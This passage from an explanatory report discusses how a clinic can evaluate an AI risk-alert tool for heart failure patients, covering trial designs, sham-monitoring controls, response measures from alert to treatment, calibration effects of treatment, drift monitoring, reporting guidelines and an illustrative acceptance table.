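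In a stepped-wedge trial, all clinics start without the tool and switch to it one after another, in random order. Fosset and colleagues cite a trial of this kind by Manz and colleagues, in which predictions of death combined with prompts to doctors led to more conversations about care goals with high-risk cancer patients. The design suits a health system that has already decided to introduce a tool everywhere. But the tool is always in wider use later in the trial, so the analysis has to separate its effect from other changes over time. For this reason, Pletcher and colleagues prefer groups that run side by side.

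The timing of randomisation also affects how many patients a trial needs. Suppose 30% of patients will have an alert, and acting on it cuts their risk of admission from 20% to 10%. The other 70% have a 3% risk either way. If the trial randomises everyone at the start, admissions fall only from 8.1% to 5.1%, and it needs about 1,070 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it randomises patients at their first alert, it needs about 200 in each group, though researchers would have to monitor about 1,300 people to find those 400. A clinic with 1,000 patients would have to join with others to run either design.

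A trial that randomises patients at their first alert cannot detect harm to those who never get one, such as a man who ignores his symptoms because he trusts the watch to warn him.

### What a sham-monitoring group controls for

Besides getting a risk score, patients in a monitoring programme wear a device, know that someone is watching and receive extra calls. In the Italian HeartLogic study, a call made after an alert revealed that a man had stopped taking his diuretic, but a routine call might have revealed this too.

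Patients in a sham-monitoring group have the same device as the alert group, but nobody acts on their data. The control groups in LINK-HF2 and ALLEVIATE-HF were close to this. Such a group controls for the effect of wearing the device and, if patients do not know which group they are in, for the effect of feeling watched. Controlling for the effect of the calls requires a third group, whose members receive as many calls as the alert group but at random times.

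| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| Alerts against sham monitoring | The whole response to alerts helps, including the extra contact |
| Alerts against random calls | The score helps staff choose whom to call and when |
| Random calls against sham monitoring | Contact helps, whatever the score |

If random calls work as well as alerts, the clinic can hire a nurse instead of using the software. A nurse who finds a problem during a random call must still act on it, so patients in this group receive real care, which makes it harder to show that the score adds any benefit. Staff should tell patients in every group to report symptoms as if nobody were monitoring them.

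Researchers also have to search for outcomes equally thoroughly in each group. Pletcher and colleagues warn that health records capture outpatient events mainly when patients seek care. Patients who receive more calls may have more minor events on record only because someone asked about them. Hospital admissions are safer to compare, if the researchers can also find admissions to other hospitals.

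Fosset and colleagues argue that conventional trials suit AI poorly, because developers may update a model before the trial ends. They favour adaptive trials, which can add a new version of the model as another group and drop an old one. The concern is reasonable for a trial like ALLEVIATE-HF, which took almost five years. But much of what such a trial tests, including the nurses, calls and diuretics, stays the same when the model changes. So a result about the whole programme can remain useful after an update if the new version flags similar patients.

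### Measuring each step from alert to treatment

If a trial reports only admissions, readers cannot tell why a tool failed. Tariq Ahmad and Andrew Sauer propose the first five measures below in an editorial on ALLEVIATE-HF, which the American College of Cardiology quotes. The last three measures and all the definitions are this report's suggestions.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to acknowledgement | Time from sending the alert until a named person opens it |
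| Share acted on within 48 to 72 hours | Alerts followed by the specified treatment, test or visit, divided by all alerts |
| Overrides | Alerts that a clinician rejects as wrong or irrelevant |
| Reasons for deferral | Alerts on which a clinician postpones action, sorted by reason |
| Completed escalations | Alerts that reach the next person and get a decision, divided by all that should have |
| Staff minutes | All time spent, including false alerts and unanswered calls |
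| Treatment changes | Changes in drug or dose, in both groups |
| Harms | Low blood pressure, kidney injury, falls and unnecessary visits, in both groups |

Averages can hide slow responses to alerts. In *Efficacy of the Cardiac Implantable Electronic Device Multisensory Triage-HF Algorithm*, the median time to handle an alert was two days, but a quarter of alerts took nine days or more. Responses that slow would often be too late for alerts from the LINK-HF chest patch, so a clinic should report the time within which staff handled 90% of alerts as well as the median.

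*Decongestive treatment adjustments in heart failure patients remotely monitored* offers a rough benchmark for the share of alerts that clinicians act on. In that study, clinicians took action to treat heart failure after 137 of 242 HeartLogic alerts (56%). A clinic shouldn't push this figure towards 100%, since some alerts are false.

### What each failure pattern suggests

| Pattern | Likely explanation | What to do next |
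|---|---|---|
| Slow acknowledgement | Wrong channel, a gap in the rota or too many alerts | Compare response times by weekday and by recipient |
| Quick acknowledgement, little action | Staff doubt the score, cannot prescribe or have no clear instruction | Interview staff and read their reasons for deferral |
| Many deferrals for the same reason | The alerts often concern patients the plan does not cover | Change the plan for those patients |
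| Escalations that stop halfway | The next person does not know about the duty or has not accepted it | Send a dummy alert and follow it |
| Prompt treatment, no fewer admissions | The treatment is wrong or late, or the patients would have stayed well anyway | Check causes and lead times |
| More treatment and more harm | False alerts are leading to unnecessary doses | Require a direct test before treatment |

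Several patterns can occur together. In the OptiLink HF trial, most alerts led to no action, and clinicians were often late when they did act, according to *Digital Technologies to Support Better Outcome and Experience of Care*. Delivering alerts faster would not alone have fixed both problems.

### Why a successful score can look inaccurate

When treatment prompted by a score works, the model can look worse even though it is as good as before. Suppose the imaginary clinic's score flags 160 of the 200 patients who would deteriorate in a year, a sensitivity of 80%. Nurses treat all 160 and prevent deterioration in half of them. The records now show 80 deteriorations after an alert and 40 without one, so measured sensitivity falls to 80/120, or 67%. The flagged patients also deteriorate half as often as predicted, so the score appears to overestimate their risk.

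Treatment can also change the score. Llewellyn and colleagues point out that patients spent 17% of their time in alert in the MultiSENSE study, where clinicians could not see the HeartLogic index, and 9% in Liverpool, where staff acted on it. Differences between the patients may explain part of the gap, but a clinic should expect somewhat fewer alerts after launch than in its silent run.

If a developer retrains the model on these records, the model may give too little weight to the danger signs that nurses now act on. Patients with those signs would then get lower scores, and nurses would stop calling them.

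The least biased measure of accuracy comes from patients whose scores nobody acts on, either in the silent run or in a trial's sham-monitoring group. Once a trial has shown that alerts help, withholding them to measure accuracy would be hard to justify. Fosset and colleagues describe statistical methods that estimate what would have happened without treatment by weighting treated and untreated patients differently. These methods need good records of who received treatment and why, and they fail if nearly everyone with an alert is treated.

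### Monitoring for drift

Drift is a gradual loss of accuracy as patients, devices or working habits change. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems at one Russian medical centre for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models during that time. The table shows AUROC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low.

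| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before launch | Slope in months 0–5 | Slope after month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis from laboratory tests | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In the first two systems, AUROC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, while calibration was already getting worse. A clinic that checked only AUROC would have noticed the decline late. The decline was more closely linked to missing and delayed data than to changes in the patients. Staff can see missing and delayed data at once, whereas some outcomes took weeks to reach the records. Successful treatment may explain part of the apparent decline, since the deterioration and sepsis tools prompted staff to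 act. None of the systems used data from watches, where software updates and loose straps could also cause a decline.

The imaginary clinic could check three things on different schedules:

- every day, the share of patients with a valid score, the age of the latest readings and any new software versions
- every week, the number of alerts, compared with the usual variation in the silent run
- every three months, calibration, missed deteriorations and the measures of staff response, overall and by group

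After an update, the new version should run silently before it replaces the old one. Fosset and colleagues give an example with a seven-day test. In a week, the imaginary clinic could see whether the number of alerts had jumped, but it would see only about four deteriorations, far too few to check calibration. Replaying several months of stored data through the new version would be a better test.

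*Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found many calls for clear ownership and rules for retiring a model, but little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire one in practice.

### Reporting guidelines

Reporting guidelines list what a paper has to tell its readers. Fosset and colleagues compare six that cover clinical AI.

| Guideline | What it covers |
|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Developing and validating a prediction model |
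| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of diagnostic accuracy |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small-scale clinical evaluation, including how staff use the tool |
| SPIRIT-AI (2020) | The protocol for a trial |
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | The results of a trial |
| PROBAST+AI (2025) | Judging a prediction model study for bias and relevance |

The report of a limited launch should follow DECIDE-AI. A randomised trial should follow SPIRIT-AI for its protocol and CONSORT-AI for its results. A paper can follow these guidelines fully and still describe a weak study. PROBAST+AI, unlike the others, helps a buyer judge quality. Pletcher and colleagues ask researchers to publish screenshots and, where possible, computer code, so that another clinic can see what staff saw.

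### An acceptance table for a clinic

Regulatory clearance does not replace these tests. HealthDay (2026) reports a study of 1,357 FDA-authorised AI devices, only three of which researchers had evaluated for clinical effectiveness. El-Medany and colleagues note that clearance may apply only to a particular combination of software and hardware. A buyer should therefore check that it covers the watch its patients wear.

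Buyers in the United Kingdom can also ask for a clinical safety case, which sets out what could go wrong and how the clinic will prevent it. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities*, a National Health Service team used a silent run to help prepare one.

The targets below are examples for the imaginary clinic with 1,000 patients. They assume its original threshold and a technician's check, which together leave the nurse about ten alerts a day. A real clinic should set its own targets before it sees any results. If the tool misses a target, the clinic fixes the problem and repeats that stage.

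| Stage | Illustrative target | Evidence to ask the seller for |
|---|---|---|
| Before buying | Accuracy results from the same watch and similar patients | A validation study that follows TRIPOD+AI, with calibration and results by group |
| Silent run, three months or more | No more than 12 alerts a day reach the nurse, at least 35% of them true; 85% of patients have a valid score; deteriorations within 30% of the number predicted | Silent-run results from another clinic, including alerts per 1,000 patients per day |
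| Usability test | Nurses choose the right action within 90 seconds in 90% of cases and notice 80% of the traps | A test with working nurses, including cases in which the score was wrong |
| Limited launch | 60 treatments without serious harm; 90% of alerts opened within one working day; a treatment or a recorded reason for 90% within 72 hours | Staff minutes per alert, reasons for deferral and all reported harms |
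| Controlled trial | Fewer heart failure admissions than in the control group, by more than chance would explain, with no increase in serious harm | A registered protocol and full results, including treatment changes in both groups |
| Routine use | Checks completed on schedule; alerts paused the same day if a stopping rule applies | A contract that promises notice of every update, access to raw scores and the right to switch alerts off |
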